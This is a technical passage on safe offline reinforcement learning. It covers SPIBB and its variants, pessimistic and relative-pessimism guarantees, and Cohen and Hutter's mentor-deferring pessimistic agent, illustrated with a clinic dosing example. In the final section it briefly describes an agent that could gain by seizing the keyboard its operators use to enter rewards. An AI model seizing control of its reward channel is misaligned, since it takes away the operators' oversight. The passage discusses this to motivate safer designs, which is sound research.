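SPIBB keeps the threshold but applies it pair by pair. The algorithm has five steps:

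1. Count how often each state-action pair occurs in the log.
2. Put every pair with a count below N∧ into the *bootstrapped set*. The user chooses N∧.
3. Estimate a model of the environment from the frequencies and average rewards in the log.
4. Starting from the baseline, work out the value of each action in this model. In each state, give every bootstrapped action exactly the probability that the baseline gives it, and give all the remaining probability to the best of the other actions.
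5. Repeat the fourth step with the new policy until it stops changing.

Laroche and colleagues illustrate the fourth step with a state that has four actions. The last column shows a variant of the algorithm.

| Action | Estimated value | Baseline | Enough data | SPIBB | Variant (Π≤b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | No | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 40% | Yes | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 3 | 30% | Yes | 70% | 80% |
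| 4 | 4 | 20% | No | 20% | 20% |

Action 4 has the highest estimate, but that estimate is based on few records, so SPIBB leaves its share at 20%. SPIBB moves the 40% that the baseline gave to action 2 to action 3. The variant, Π≤b-SPIBB, may lower the share of a bootstrapped action but never raise it, so it also drops action 1. This variant has no safety theorem, because action 1 may look bad only by chance in its few records.

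### What the theorem allows

For the original algorithm, Laroche and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the new policy's expected return is no more than ζ below the baseline's, where

ζ = (4V_max / (1 − γ)) · √( (2 / N∧) · ln( 2|S||A|2^|S| / δ ) ) − [ ρ(π_new, M̂) − ρ(π_b, M̂) ]

and M̂ is the estimated model.

The first term accounts for errors in that model. The square root in it is the error e for a pair that has only just reached the threshold. The factor V_max/(1 − γ) converts an error about one step into an error about the whole return, since wrong probabilities can add error again at each later step. The 4 arises because the model may misjudge both the new policy and the baseline, and the proof allows 2 for each. Laroche and colleagues suspect that 1 each would be enough, but they have not proved it.

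The bracket is the gain under the estimated model. Since the baseline is one of the policies SPIBB may return, this gain cannot be negative, so it can only reduce the shortfall. If it is larger than the first term, ζ is negative and the theorem guarantees a real improvement. Raising N∧ shrinks the first term but leaves fewer places where the policy can improve, which tends to shrink the gain too.

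Rare pairs do not appear in the formula. The proof treats a well-covered choice and the copied baseline behaviour that follows it as one long action, which lasts until the policy next makes a choice of its own. Since the baseline produced the log, the log can be used to estimate how such stretches turn out on average, even if it holds little data on any single rare action inside them. The theorem therefore requires that the baseline itself collected the data.

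Long sequences weaken this guarantee much less than they weaken guarantees based on importance weighting. For a fixed V_max, the shortfall grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), which roughly measures how many steps ahead matter. But the theorem applies only to a finite set of states, and its 2^|S| term makes the required count grow roughly in proportion to the number of states.

### Three thresholds in the clinic

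The clinic has one state, three actions and γ = 0. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so V_max = 1. With δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln 240 = 5.48, and the first term of ζ is 4√(10.96/N∧). Suppose the 1,000 patients who received A had an average reward of 0.7992. The estimated gain from "always A" is then 0.7992 − 0.7099 = 0.0893.

| Threshold N∧ | Bootstrapped doses | Policy returned | Shortfall ζ that the theorem allows |
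|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | N | A for everybody | 1.24 |
| 1,000 | N | A for everybody | 0.33 |
| 2,000 | A and N | The clinician's 90/10 mixture | 0.30 |

At a threshold of 100, U and A are both free and A gets 100%. At 2,000, A has too few records and stays at 10%, N stays at 0%, and U, the only free dose, gets the remaining 90%, which reproduces the baseline. No threshold gives a policy between these two.

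The theorem's guarantee is of little use in any of these cases. A shortfall of 1.24 is more than any policy can lose on a scale from 0 to 1. At 2,000 the formula still allows a loss of 0.30, although the returned policy is the baseline itself, so the actual loss is zero. To guarantee no loss from "always A", the first term would have to shrink to 0.0893, which takes about 22,000 patients on A. Because the clinician gives A to one patient in ten, the log would need about 220,000 patients. The importance-weighted test accepted the same policy with data from 760 patients who had received A.

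The test needs less data because it evaluates only one policy and uses the spread of the recorded results. The SPIBB theorem does not use the spread, and it has to hold for whatever policy the algorithm returns. With many visits per patient, the test would need more data than the theorem. The figure of 22,000 also depends partly on how the rewards are written. Subtracting 0.5 from every reward halves V_max and reduces the figure to about 5,500 without changing anything about the clinic.

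### A hundred thousand logs

In their main tests of SPIBB, Laroche and colleagues generated a random log, trained a policy on it with each method, and measured each policy's true expected return in the simulator. They did this 100,000 times for each setting and reported the average return over all runs and over the worst 1% of runs. The second average is a demanding test, because if it is above the baseline, fewer than 1% of runs ended below the baseline.

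The first environment was a 5 × 5 grid in which the program moved in the direction it chose 75% of the time and otherwise slipped sideways or backwards. Reaching the far corner earned 1, discounted by γ = 0.95 per step. The baseline's expected return was 0.4, and the best possible return was 0.6. The logs held between 10 and 10,000 trajectories.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on the estimated model improved on the baseline on average, but its worst runs were very bad, sometimes even with large logs. The cause was again a rare action that had turned out well by luck, which even a large log could contain. A method that optimises the return in the worst plausible environment did worse still. Its policy stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, and never headed for the goal. The comparison with the baseline matters because a policy that heads for a poorly known region looks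 bad when judged only by its own worst case, even if the baseline also heads there and does well.

RaMDP, which subtracts a penalty from the reward of rarely tried actions, had an excellent average at one penalty setting, 0.003, but some of its runs on small logs were catastrophic. At 0.004 it avoided the goal, and at 0.002 it behaved like ordinary learning. Both versions of SPIBB stayed safe at nearly all thresholds. The exception was the original version with a low threshold and logs of only 10 trajectories. The variant, which has no theorem, performed better than the original, and Laroche and colleagues found it safer in most settings.

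High-confidence policy improvement was nearly safe but far from the best policy. Laroche and colleagues tried values of δ from 0.1 to 1 and kept 0.9 as the best compromise between average and worst-case results. A δ of 0.9 permits failure up to nine times in ten, so they compared SPIBB with a test that had almost no safety margin. They also used the t-test bound because they found the exact one too conservative. Their version measures eleven mixtures of the old and new policies on the same held-out records and returns the one with the highest bound, so it also drops the rule of one candidate, one test. The result is still informative about the method's caution, since a t-test at a strict δ would have changed the policy less often.

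A second series used randomly generated environments with 50 states and baselines of varying quality. With a poor baseline, ordinary learning was better and safer than SPIBB, which was too cautious on small logs. SPIBB helped most when the baseline was close to the best possible policy, where only the SPIBB algorithms remained safe in the worst 1% of runs. Laroche and colleagues acknowledge that even these could do slightly worse than the baseline, as the theorem permits.

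They also let a random policy collect the data on the grid, which broke one of the theorem's conditions. SPIBB still beat its rivals, but it was no longer completely safe with thresholds of 10 or less and logs of 20 trajectories or fewer. Here the original version did slightly better than the variant. Laroche and colleagues explain that the variant usually does better because a sensible baseline tends to choose better-than-average actions. The actions such a baseline seldom takes are often poor, so dropping them is usually right.

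In the last experiment, a simulated helicopter has to land near a target. The states are continuous and no exact position recurs, so a plain count would be 0 or 1 for every state-action pair. Laroche and colleagues therefore counted nearby states with the same action, weighted by their distance, and combined this "pseudo-count" with a neural network called a DQN. They ran 300 trainings per setting, on logs of 10,000 to 30,000 transitions. The ordinary DQN did much worse than the baseline on average, and its worst 10% of runs scored as badly as the task allows. The SPIBB version improved on the baseline on average with a threshold of at least 1, and also in the worst 10% of runs with a threshold of at least 8. The theorem does not cover this experiment, because it applies only to a finite list of states with true counts.

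### A softer limit, and a proof that failed

The hard threshold treats a pair with 999 records quite differently from one with 1,000. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced it with a budget. In every state, the new policy must satisfy

Σₐ e(s, a) · |π_new(a | s) − π_b(a | s)| ≤ ε.

Each change in an action's probability is weighted by an error, which is larger for actions with fewer records. In the clinic, a version of the error function that leaves out the term 2^|S| gives a weight of 0.033 for dose U, 0.098 for A and infinity for N. Moving patients from U to A changes both probabilities, so the two weights add, and a limit of 0.05 on the total weighted change lets A's share rise from 10% to 48%. Plain SPIBB cannot set a partial limit of this kind.

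Nadjahi and colleagues described the Soft-SPIBB method as provably safe. One of their theorems applies only if the algorithm stops after a single round of improvement. The other covers the full algorithm but assumes that the expected error at the next step is at most κ times the error at the current one, with κ smaller than 1/γ. Roughly, this means that uncertainty must not grow too fast from one step to the next.

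Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, showed that the assumption can fail for any discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Their counterexample has one starting state with a single action, which leads to one of n final states with equal probability. If the log holds N visits to the starting state, it holds about N/n visits to each final state. The error falls with the square root of the count, so the error at the next step is at least √n times the present one. The assumption fails once √n exceeds 1/γ, so two final states are enough for any γ above 0.71.

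Such branching is common. In the random environments that Nadjahi and colleagues had used, Scholl and colleagues also found no combination of baseline and log that satisfied the assumption for discount factors above 0.6. By then other authors had repeated the safety claim. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019), which extends SPIBB to a baseline known only from its logged data, describes Soft-SPIBB as having a looser safety bound and safely finding better policies.

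To repair the method, Scholl and colleagues required the new policy to score at least as well as the baseline in every state, judged by the average returns in the log. They proved that, under this condition, the shortfall is at most εG_max/(1 − γ) with probability at least 1 − δ over the logs the baseline might produce, where G_max bounds the size of any return. In the clinic, a budget of 0.05 therefore permits a shortfall of at most 0.05. The proof requires independent returns for each state-action pair. Returns from patients who each come once meet this requirement, but returns from overlapping stretches of one long run do not.

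A failed proof is not evidence that an algorithm behaves badly, and the experiments suggest that this one does not. Scholl and colleagues ran each method 10,000 times on the random environments and on Wet Chicken, in which a boat earns more reward the closer it floats to a waterfall but has to start again if it goes over. The repaired algorithm did almost as well as the unrepaired one. The best performer in the family was another version without a proof, which counts increases in an action's probability against the budget, but not decreases. As with SPIBB's own variant, the restrictions needed for the proof prevented changes that usually improved performance.

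The same experiments compared two ways of using uncertainty. Methods that lower the estimated value of uncertain actions, such as RaMDP, performed better on average, especially with plenty of data. Methods that limit which policies the algorithm may choose, such as the SPIBB family, did better in the worst 1% of runs when data were scarce. The better choice depends on how bad a rare failure would be.

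### Adding known dangers and learned states

Galesloot and colleagues object that SPIBB takes the safety of its baseline for granted. They add a *shield*, which removes dangerous actions before the algorithm optimises anything. The user specifies which states to avoid, which to reach, and which transitions are possible. From the log, the method calculates a high-confidence range for each transition probability. The shield keeps an action only if it leaves the program a chance greater than 1 − θ of reaching a target state without entering an unsafe one, even with the worst probabilities in those ranges. It also removes actions that fail this test from the baseline, which the algorithm falls back on.

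Over 1,000 runs on each of four simulated tasks, shielded SPIBB generally did better than the plain version when logs were small, and the two mostly converged as the logs grew. On the largest task, a version of Pacman with about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run. The guarantee covers only the risk from each state onwards, assuming the program takes the safest actions from then on. It does not count risk already taken, so small permitted risks can add up over long runs.

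In 2021, Satija and colleagues extended safe policy improvement to several objectives at once, and other groups have adapted it to environments that change or that the program can observe only in part. *Deep SPI* (2025) works with learned models of the environment. It notes that SPIBB and its relatives assume that the states are given and leave out representation learning, in which a neural network learns which situations to treat as alike. For camera images or free text, this step determines which situations are counted together, so a bad representation could make an unfamiliar situation look well covered by the data.

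### Seven records or two million

The thresholds that work in experiments are far smaller than those the theorem requires. In Scholl and colleagues' tests, the best threshold for SPIBB was 10 on the random environments and 7 on Wet Chicken. In 2026, Galesloot and colleagues still used 3 on three of their tasks and 7 on the fourth. For Wet Chicken, which has 25 states and 5 actions, Scholl and colleagues asked how large the threshold N∧ must be to guarantee a shortfall of at most 8, when the baseline's return is about 30. With δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 2.07 million records for every state-action pair that the policy may change. (They print 1,832,114, which the formula gives for δ = 0.95.) With N∧ = 7, the theorem's bound on the shortfall is more than 4,000, on a task where returns run from 0 to 80.

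The repaired soft algorithm needs less data, but still a lot. Scholl and colleagues set its budget so that the theorem guaranteed a return of at least 21.5, below the baseline's 29.5. With 100,000 recorded steps, the worst 1% of its policies averaged 30.4. With a million steps they averaged 32.1, or 35.4 with an error function that accounts for the scatter of the returns. The best possible policy scores 43.1. The bound held in all 10,000 runs, although the settings required it to hold in only 99% of them, which suggests it is too loose.

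*More for Less* (Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues, 2023) removes the term 2^|S|, which is there because an action might lead to any state. The proof replaces each such transition with a chain of yes-or-no steps that has the same probabilities. The first step determines whether the next state is state 1. If it isn't, the second determines whether it is state 2, and so on. Each step has only two outcomes, so its probabilities are easier to estimate. The algorithm doesn't change, because the chain exists only in the proof. The logarithm in the formula becomes ln(8|S|²|A|²/δ), so the required count now grows with the logarithm of the number of states.

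For an environment with 100 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.95 and a permitted shortfall of 0.1, the standard formula requires about 100 million records per state-action pair and the new one about 21 million. Wienhöft and colleagues say that a further refinement still requires over 10 million, which they call infeasible. In the clinic, with its single state, the new formula is worse than the old one. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* instead tries to reduce the data needed by using known structure that the transition probabilities share.

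For their experiments, Wienhöft and colleagues therefore went back to choosing N∧ by hand. They computed the ζ that the old theorem gives for that N∧, then used the new formulas to find a smaller N∧ with the same ζ. On the grid, the sharpest formula let SPIBB start improving on the baseline with logs about half as large. This is more efficient, but the guarantee is still the very weak one that comes with a hand-picked threshold.

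Small thresholds work much better than the theory predicts, partly because the proof must hold even when the estimates are wrong by the maximum amount, in the most damaging direction, at every step, whereas errors in real logs partly cancel. Another reason is that the baselines in these tests were mostly sensible, so copying them rarely hurt performance much.

However, the benchmarks favor the method because researchers picked the working thresholds by trying several values and measuring the resulting policies in the true environment, over thousands of logs. A clinic has one log and no true environment in which to test a policy before it treats anyone. It could use a threshold of 7 or 10 from the literature, but no theorem guarantees that a threshold that was safe on a 25-state river is safe for its patients. With a threshold of 10, SPIBB would treat dose A as well understood after ten patients,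 although a group of ten has a 99% chance of containing no case of the grave harm.

For short problems like the clinic's, a user can run SPIBB with a small threshold on one part of the log to get a candidate policy, then use the importance-weighted test on the rest to decide whether to accept it. The guarantee then comes entirely from the test, so a badly chosen threshold leads only to a rejected candidate. This doesn't work for long sequences of decisions, where importance weights become unreliable. There, a user with an ordinary amount of data has to choose between a threshold that the theorem supports, which will nearly always return the baseline, and a smaller one that has worked in simulations.

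## Matching any policy that the data cover

SPIBB guarantees a result close to that of the policy that produced the log. If that policy is mediocre, SPIBB guarantees only a mediocre result, though the log may contain good evidence for a better policy. In the clinic, 1,000 patients received dose A and nearly all did well, but a guarantee tied to the clinician's 0.7099 does not reflect that evidence.

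Since about 2020, theorists have worked on a more ambitious guarantee, that the learned policy will perform nearly as well as the best policy that the log covers. Their methods rely on *pessimism*, which means scoring each option at the lowest value that is plausible given the log and taking the option with the highest score. Cohen and Hutter's agent applies the same idea to a Bayesian belief about its environment.

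### Covering one policy or all of them

To measure coverage, theorists compare how often a policy visits each state-action pair with how often the log does. Let d_π(s, a) be the share of its time that policy π spends taking action a in state s, and d_b(s, a) the same share for the policy that produced the log. The *concentrability coefficient* of π is

C = max d_π(s, a) / d_b(s, a),

where the maximum runs over all states and actions. If C is 10, everything that π does occurs in the log at least a tenth as often as it would under π. C cannot be less than 1, because the shares of both policies add up to 1. In the clinic, with one state, the shares are just the proportions of patients who get each dose.

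| Comparison policy | Largest ratio | C |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician's 90/10 mixture | 0.9/0.9 and 0.1/0.1 | 1 |
| U for everybody | 1/0.9 | 1.11 |
| Half A, half U | 0.5/0.1 | 5 |
| A for everybody | 1/0.1 | 10 |
| Any policy that sometimes gives N | Division by zero | Infinite |

Older theory usually required the log to cover every policy. Yin and Wang (2021), in *Towards Instance-Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning with Pessimism*, list the conditions in use. The strictest requires the old policy to visit every reachable state-action pair with some minimum probability. A slightly looser one requires C to be finite for all policies. The clinic's log fails both, however many patients it contains, because some policies give N. The weakest, *single-policy concentrability*, requires the log to cover only one optimal policy. If A is the best dose, the clinic meets it with C = 10.

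Real logs are more likely to meet the weak condition because professional decision-makers avoid actions they think are bad. But nobody can check the condition from the log, which contains no evidence about whether N is the best dose.

### From a lower confidence value to a bound

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, explain why picking the action with the highest estimated value goes wrong. They split the gap between a learned policy and the optimal one into several errors. One comes from misjudging the actions that the optimal policy takes. Another comes from misjudging the actions that the learned policy takes. This second error is more troublesome because the same records determine both the estimates and the choice of action. Even if every action were worth zero, the highest estimate would usually be above zero. They call this effect spurious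 correlation.

Pessimism removes it. For a single decision, the argument has three steps:

1. For each action a, compute the average recorded reward r̂(a) and a margin b(a), such that with probability at least 1 − δ every true mean r(a) lies within b(a) of its average.
2. Choose the action â with the highest *lower confidence value*, r̂(a) − b(a).
3. Compare â with any other action a. The true mean of â is at least its lower confidence value, which is at least that of a. The lower confidence value of a is at least r(a) − 2b(a), because r̂(a) may be too low by b(a) and the rule then subtracts b(a) again.

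So r(a) − r(â) ≤ 2b(a), which does not depend on the margin of the chosen action. The rule no longer picks a rarely tried action just because its few results were lucky, though it may overlook one that is good.

With several decisions, the algorithm works backwards from the last step and subtracts a margin Γ at each one. Jin and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy falls short of the optimal one by at most

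2 · E_π [ Γ₁(s₁, a₁) + … + Γ_H(s_H, a_H) ],

where H is the number of steps in a run and the expectation follows the optimal policy π. Only uncertainty along that policy's own path counts. They also prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Their only condition on the log is that it comes from the environment in question. Whoever collected it may have changed their way of choosing actions halfway through in response to the results, whereas SPIBB's theorem needs a fixed baseline and importance weighting needs known probabilities.

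### Where C enters

Suppose the log holds n runs and each reward lies between 0 and 1. The log then contains about n · d_b(s, a) records of the pair (s, a) at a given step. The margin for that pair is roughly H/√(n · d_b(s, a)), since the remaining rewards can add up to H. By the definition of C, d_b is at least d_π/C, so the margin is at most H√(C/(n · d_π)). If the comparison policy takes one action per state, weighting each margin by d_π and summing over the S states gives at most H√(SC/n) per step. Summing over H steps gives a shortfall of order √(H⁴SC/n).

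This is the rate that Yin and Wang obtain with a simple margin. They then replace H in the margin with the observed scatter of later rewards. A run whose total cannot exceed H cannot scatter by as much as H at every step, and this saves a factor of √H. The result is a shortfall of order

√(H³SC/n),

which matches the best that any method can achieve in the worst case, apart from constants and logarithms. To come within ε of the comparison policy, the log therefore needs on the order of H³SC/ε² runs. For 25 states, 10 steps, C = 10 and ε = 1 on a scale of 0 to 10, that is 250,000 runs before constants.

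Shi, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, count single steps instead of runs, so the same requirement becomes H⁴SC/ε². Their algorithm updates action values directly, without building a model of the environment. The plain version needs H² times more data than this, but a second version, which reduces the variance of the updates, meets the requirement when ε is small.

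C is a crude summary, because a single poorly covered pair can determine it. Yin and Wang's main bound instead adds up the actual ratios along the optimal policy's path, so a poorly covered pair that the policy seldom visits adds little to the bound.

The log may also contain no record of the action the comparison policy would take. For single decisions with S possible situations, Rashidinejad and colleagues bound the expected loss from this by 4SC/(9n). With ten patients in the clinic, the chance that none received A is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The bound for "always A" is 0.44 with ten patients and 0.0044 with 1,000.

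### Comparing with the baseline

Some of these theorems hold for any comparison policy, while others are stated only for an optimal one. Jin and colleagues, Yin and Wang, and Shi and colleagues state their results for an optimal policy. Rashidinejad and colleagues' proof for single decisions holds for any comparison policy. The result in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) also covers any policy in the set that the algorithm searches.

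The difference matters to someone who wants to do no worse than before. A policy within ε of the optimum is also at most ε below the baseline, but a theorem that compares only with the optimum gives a useful ε only if the log covers an optimal policy. A theorem that holds for any comparison policy allows comparison with the baseline itself. The baseline's C is 1, the lowest possible value, so the bound is at its tightest, roughly √(H³S/n), with an extra factor if the baseline mixes several actions. The bound shrinks as the log grows but never reaches zero.

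### A hundred patients

In the clinic, rewards lie between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of √(ln(6/δ)/(2N)) for a dose with N patients. The 6 allows for errors in both directions on three doses. The table uses δ = 0.05 and compares the full log with one of only 100 patients, of whom 90 received U and 10 received A without grave harm.

| Log | Dose | Average reward | Margin | Lower confidence value |
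|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 patients | U | 0.700 | 0.016 | 0.684 |
| 10,000 patients | A | 0.799 | 0.049 | 0.750 |
| 100 patients | U | 0.700 | 0.163 | 0.537 |
| 100 patients | A | 0.800 | 0.489 | 0.311 |

Dose N has no records, so its lowest plausible value is 0 in both cases.

With the full log, the pessimistic rule gives A to everybody, which is worth 0.7992. With 100 patients, it gives U to everybody, which is worth 0.700, or 0.0099 less than the clinician achieves. The theorem still holds, since it allows a shortfall of up to 2 × (0.9 × 0.163 + 0.1 × 0.489) = 0.39 against the clinician. If one patient in ten receives A, the rule keeps choosing U until the log reaches about 1,100 patients.

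The clinician's 0.7099 includes the benefit to the patients who get A. The rule drops A because ten patients are too few to judge it, so the clinic loses that benefit. Pessimism on its own therefore doesn't guarantee that the new policy will do as well as the old one.

### Pessimism about the difference

The remedy is to be pessimistic about the *difference* between the new policy and the baseline, instead of about the new policy alone. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, use their set of plausible environments to choose

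π_new = argmax_π min_M [ ρ(π, M) − ρ(π_b, M) ],

where M ranges over that set. The baseline is one of the policies available, and its difference from itself is zero in every environment. The best worst-case difference therefore cannot be negative. If the true environment is in the set, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy is at least as good as the baseline, with no shortfall at all.

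With 100 patients in the clinic, the plausible values of U run from 0.537 to 0.863 and those of A from 0.311 to 1. Moving patients from U to A could lower their average outcome by up to 0.55, and moving them from A to U could lower it by up to 0.46. Since either change might do harm, the method keeps the clinician's mixture. With the full log, the value of A is at least 0.750 and that of U at most 0.716, so the method moves everybody to A, for a guaranteed gain of about 0.03.

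| Patients in the log | Plain pessimism returns | Relative pessimism returns |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | U for everybody (0.700) | The clinician's mixture (0.7099) |
| 2,000 | A for everybody (0.7992) | The clinician's mixture (0.7099) |
| 10,000 | A for everybody (0.7992) | A for everybody (0.7992) |

The middle row shows the drawback of relative pessimism, which changes nothing until the log has about 4,300 patients because it requires the ranges for A and U to separate completely. Plain pessimism finds the better dose sooner, but it doesn't protect the baseline's result before then.

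Relative pessimism has another advantage in longer problems. In one of Petrik and colleagues' examples, the baseline makes a known mistake in a well-understood state and acts correctly in a poorly understood one, where the outcome could be anything from −10 to +10. Correcting the mistake gains 1. A test of the new policy's worst case against the baseline's best case compares −9 with +10 and rejects the correction. Relative pessimism accepts it, because the uncertain state affects both policies in the same way and the correction gains exactly 1 in every plausible environment.

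The best solution may have to choose at random. Suppose there are two plausible environments, and the baseline earns 2 in the first and 1 in the second. One new option earns 3 and 1, and another earns 2 and 2. Each improves on the baseline in only one environment, so neither guarantees a gain. Choosing between them with a fair coin gains 1/2 on average in both environments.

Petrik and colleagues also bound how far their policy's return can fall below the optimal policy's. The bound depends on the model's errors along the optimal policy and along the baseline, and it never exceeds the baseline's own gap to the optimal policy. Their method can therefore perform nearly as well as the optimal policy when the data cover it well, while keeping the guarantee against the baseline.

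### The cost of computing it

This policy is hard to find because even finding the worst environment for one fixed policy is NP-hard. In the usual worst-case problem, an algorithm can pick the worst probabilities separately for each state and action. It cannot do that here, because the same probabilities affect both returns, and the worst environment has to be bad for the new policy and good for the baseline at once.

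The problem becomes easy when the effects of the baseline's own actions are known exactly, because the baseline's return is then a constant. Petrik and colleagues therefore propose an approximate algorithm that assumes no error for those actions. They argue that this is reasonable because the baseline usually produced the data. The assumption weakens the guarantee, however, because it shrinks the set of environments considered, and the true environment may lie outside the smaller set.

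The experiments tested the algorithm on a small grid that imitates customers using a website and on a battery that buys and sells energy at changing prices. Across 40 runs on the grid, it reliably returned safe policies and, when samples were few, improved on the baseline much more than the alternatives. Simply optimising the estimated model could produce a policy significantly worse than the baseline. On the battery problem, the algorithm was best in most cases, but that result averages only five runs.

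*Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2025) estimates a policy's long-run average reward from a single continuous log, even when the policy that produced the log is unknown. Its worst-case estimate is provably the least conservative one possible for a given rate at which the chance of overestimating falls as the log grows. Finding the policy with the best such estimate is again NP-hard in general. The paper's method for the hard step worked well in tests but can take time exponential in the number of states and actions. The estimate is pessimistic about the return itself, so using it would not by itself ensure that the chosen policy does at least as well as a baseline.

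### When there are too many states to count

With images or continuous measurements, an algorithm instead searches a class of *value functions*, such as those that a particular neural network can represent. A value function f(s, a) estimates the total reward from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. It is consistent with a record if f(s, a) is close to the recorded reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state.

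For each policy, Xie and colleagues collect all the value functions that are roughly consistent with the logged data. They score the policy by the lowest value that any of these functions gives it at the start, and choose the policy with the highest score. Taking the worst case only once avoids the excessive caution that can build up when every state-action pair has its own penalty. The bound depends on the logarithm of the number of candidate functions and policies instead of the number of states. The version with the sharpest guarantee takes too much computation to run, and a practical version has a weaker guarantee.

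The proof places two conditions on the class. *Realizability* means that the class contains a good approximation to the true value function of every policy under consideration. *Completeness* means that taking any function in the class and computing what it implies one step earlier gives a result close to some function in the class. Completeness is the more awkward condition because enlarging the class can break it, as Zhan, Huang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability*, so a bigger neural network may not fix the problem.

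Zhan and colleagues do not assume completeness, and they need the log to cover only one good policy. Their algorithm also learns how often that policy visits each state-action pair relative to the log, and it penalises departures from the log. Their proof depends on the penalty. In one problem they describe, two first actions are equally good, but one leads to a state where the log has no records of what to do next. Without the penalty, the algorithm may choose that action even with unlimited data and then act badly.

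### Relative pessimism with neural networks

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extend relative pessimism to large problems. Their method, ATAC, trains two components against each other. The *actor* is the new policy, and the *critic* is a value function. For a given policy π, training moves the critic towards the function f that minimises

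E[ f(s, π) − f(s, a) ] + λ · (inconsistency of f with the log),

where s and a are logged states and actions, f(s, π) is the value of letting π choose in s, and λ sets how strongly the records constrain the critic. The actor then maximises the first term. In effect, the critic looks for a scenario, fairly consistent with the records, in which the new policy does worse than the old one.

If π is the behavior policy, the two parts of the first term have the same average for every f, so the term is zero. For any other policy, realizability means that the critic's options include the true value function, which has zero inconsistency. The critic's minimum therefore can't exceed the policy's true advantage over the behavior policy, apart from a constant factor. So the policy that maximizes this minimum is at least as good as the behavior policy for every λ ≥ 0. At λ = 0 the method ignores rewards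 and roughly imitates the behavior policy. Cheng and colleagues suggest starting at λ = 0 and raising it step by step in live use.

This argument assumes unlimited data. With N records, the shortfall against the behavior policy is at most of order 1/√N plus a term proportional to λ/N, and imperfect training adds to it. The bound on the shortfall against any other covered policy shrinks more slowly, as N^(−1/3), and requires λ to grow as N^(2/3). With that λ, the bound against the behavior policy also shrinks only as N^(−1/3). The user therefore has to accept a weaker guarantee against the behavior policy for a better chance of finding a much better one. Petrik and colleagues avoid a shortfall because their set of environments already allows for sampling error.

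Cheng and colleagues tested ATAC on 24 data sets of simulated robots from D4RL, a public benchmark, and report medians over ten runs. The final policy beat the behavior policy on all twelve walking and running tasks, in one case raising the score from 15 to 93. In one test on a hopping robot, ATAC improved on the behavior policy for values of λ from 0.01 to 10, while plain pessimism did so only in a narrow range. They chose λ for each data set by trying policies in the simulator, as researchers did with SPIBB's thresholds.

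On the eight robot-hand data sets labelled "human" or "cloned", which derive from human demonstrations, ATAC did much worse than the behavior policy. In a pen-turning task, it scored 53 against the behavior policy's 208. All the rival methods with results on these data sets failed too. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the policy class could not represent the people's behavior, which would break the condition that the baseline is one of the available policies. *Optimization Solution Functions as Deterministic Policies for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the same game for policies that choose each action by solving an optimisation problem. There too, the policy class limits which baselines the new policy can reproduce.

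## Pessimistic agents that defer to a mentor

All the methods so far learn from a log, and none would choose the untried dose N. But each method must represent N as an option and detect that the log has no records of it. Cohen and Hutter consider an agent that acts while it learns, in a world so complex that nobody can list everything that might go wrong.

### Failures that nobody has described

Cohen and Hutter think an easy rule may be enough for a weak agent in a simple world. In each state, the agent takes only actions that it has seen the mentor take there. This rule is of little use in a complex world, because hardly any situation recurs exactly. It isn't safe in a changing world, since an action that worked for the mentor last year may be dangerous now.

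Earlier work on worst-case planning finds policies that tolerate errors in the transition probabilities, but it assumes that all of these probabilities are approximately known. An agent could estimate them all only by visiting every failure state that the policy is supposed to avoid.

Cohen and Hutter instead propose an agent that tries an untested plan only if it is quite sure that its understanding of the world still holds there. The agent keeps many models of the world and judges each plan by the worst outcome that any of the more probable models predicts. If that outcome is the worst possible one for every plan, the mentor acts instead. Nobody has to define the failure beforehand, because a rich enough set of models already includes some in which the untested plan ends badly.

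Cohen and Hutter give an informal example as motivation, and say that it doesn't settle the matter. An operator in Oxford types the agent's rewards on a keyboard, and everything the agent has seen fits two models equally well. In the first, the reward measures how satisfied the operators are. In the second, the reward is whatever number someone enters at that keyboard, so the best plan is to seize the keyboard. An ordinary Bayesian agent, which maximises its reward averaged over all its models, would gain from seizing the keyboard to find out which model is right. An agent that plans for the worse of the two models would not, because that would leave the operators dissatisfied, and the reward would be low under the first model.

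### One decision, step by step

Each of the agent's *world-models* gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward from the entire *history* of actions, observations and rewards, rather than from a state in a fixed list. The agent starts with a prior weight w(ν) for each world-model ν. After every step, it multiplies each weight by the probability that the model gave to what happened, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The value V of a policy in a model is its expected discounted reward from the present on, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

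At each step the agent does the following:

1. It ranks the world-models by weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds β.
2. It works out the value of every policy in each of these models. The lowest of a policy's values is its *pessimistic value*. The agent picks the policy with the highest pessimistic value and calls that value Y.
3. It draws one world-model at random, in proportion to the weights. It also draws a *mentor-model*, a guess about how the mentor chooses actions, from a similar belief that it updates only when the mentor acts. X is the value of following this mentor-model in this world-model.
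4. It draws a random positive number Z. If X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is 0, it queries the mentor.
5. Otherwise it takes the action that the policy from step 2 prescribes.

In symbols, the policy in step 2 is

π^β = argmax_π min_ν V_ν^π(h),

where h is the history so far and ν ranges over the models chosen in step 1.

Suppose that an agent in the clinic cares only about the current patient (γ = 0) and has three world-models left.

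| World-model | Weight | Value of U | Value of A | Value of N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
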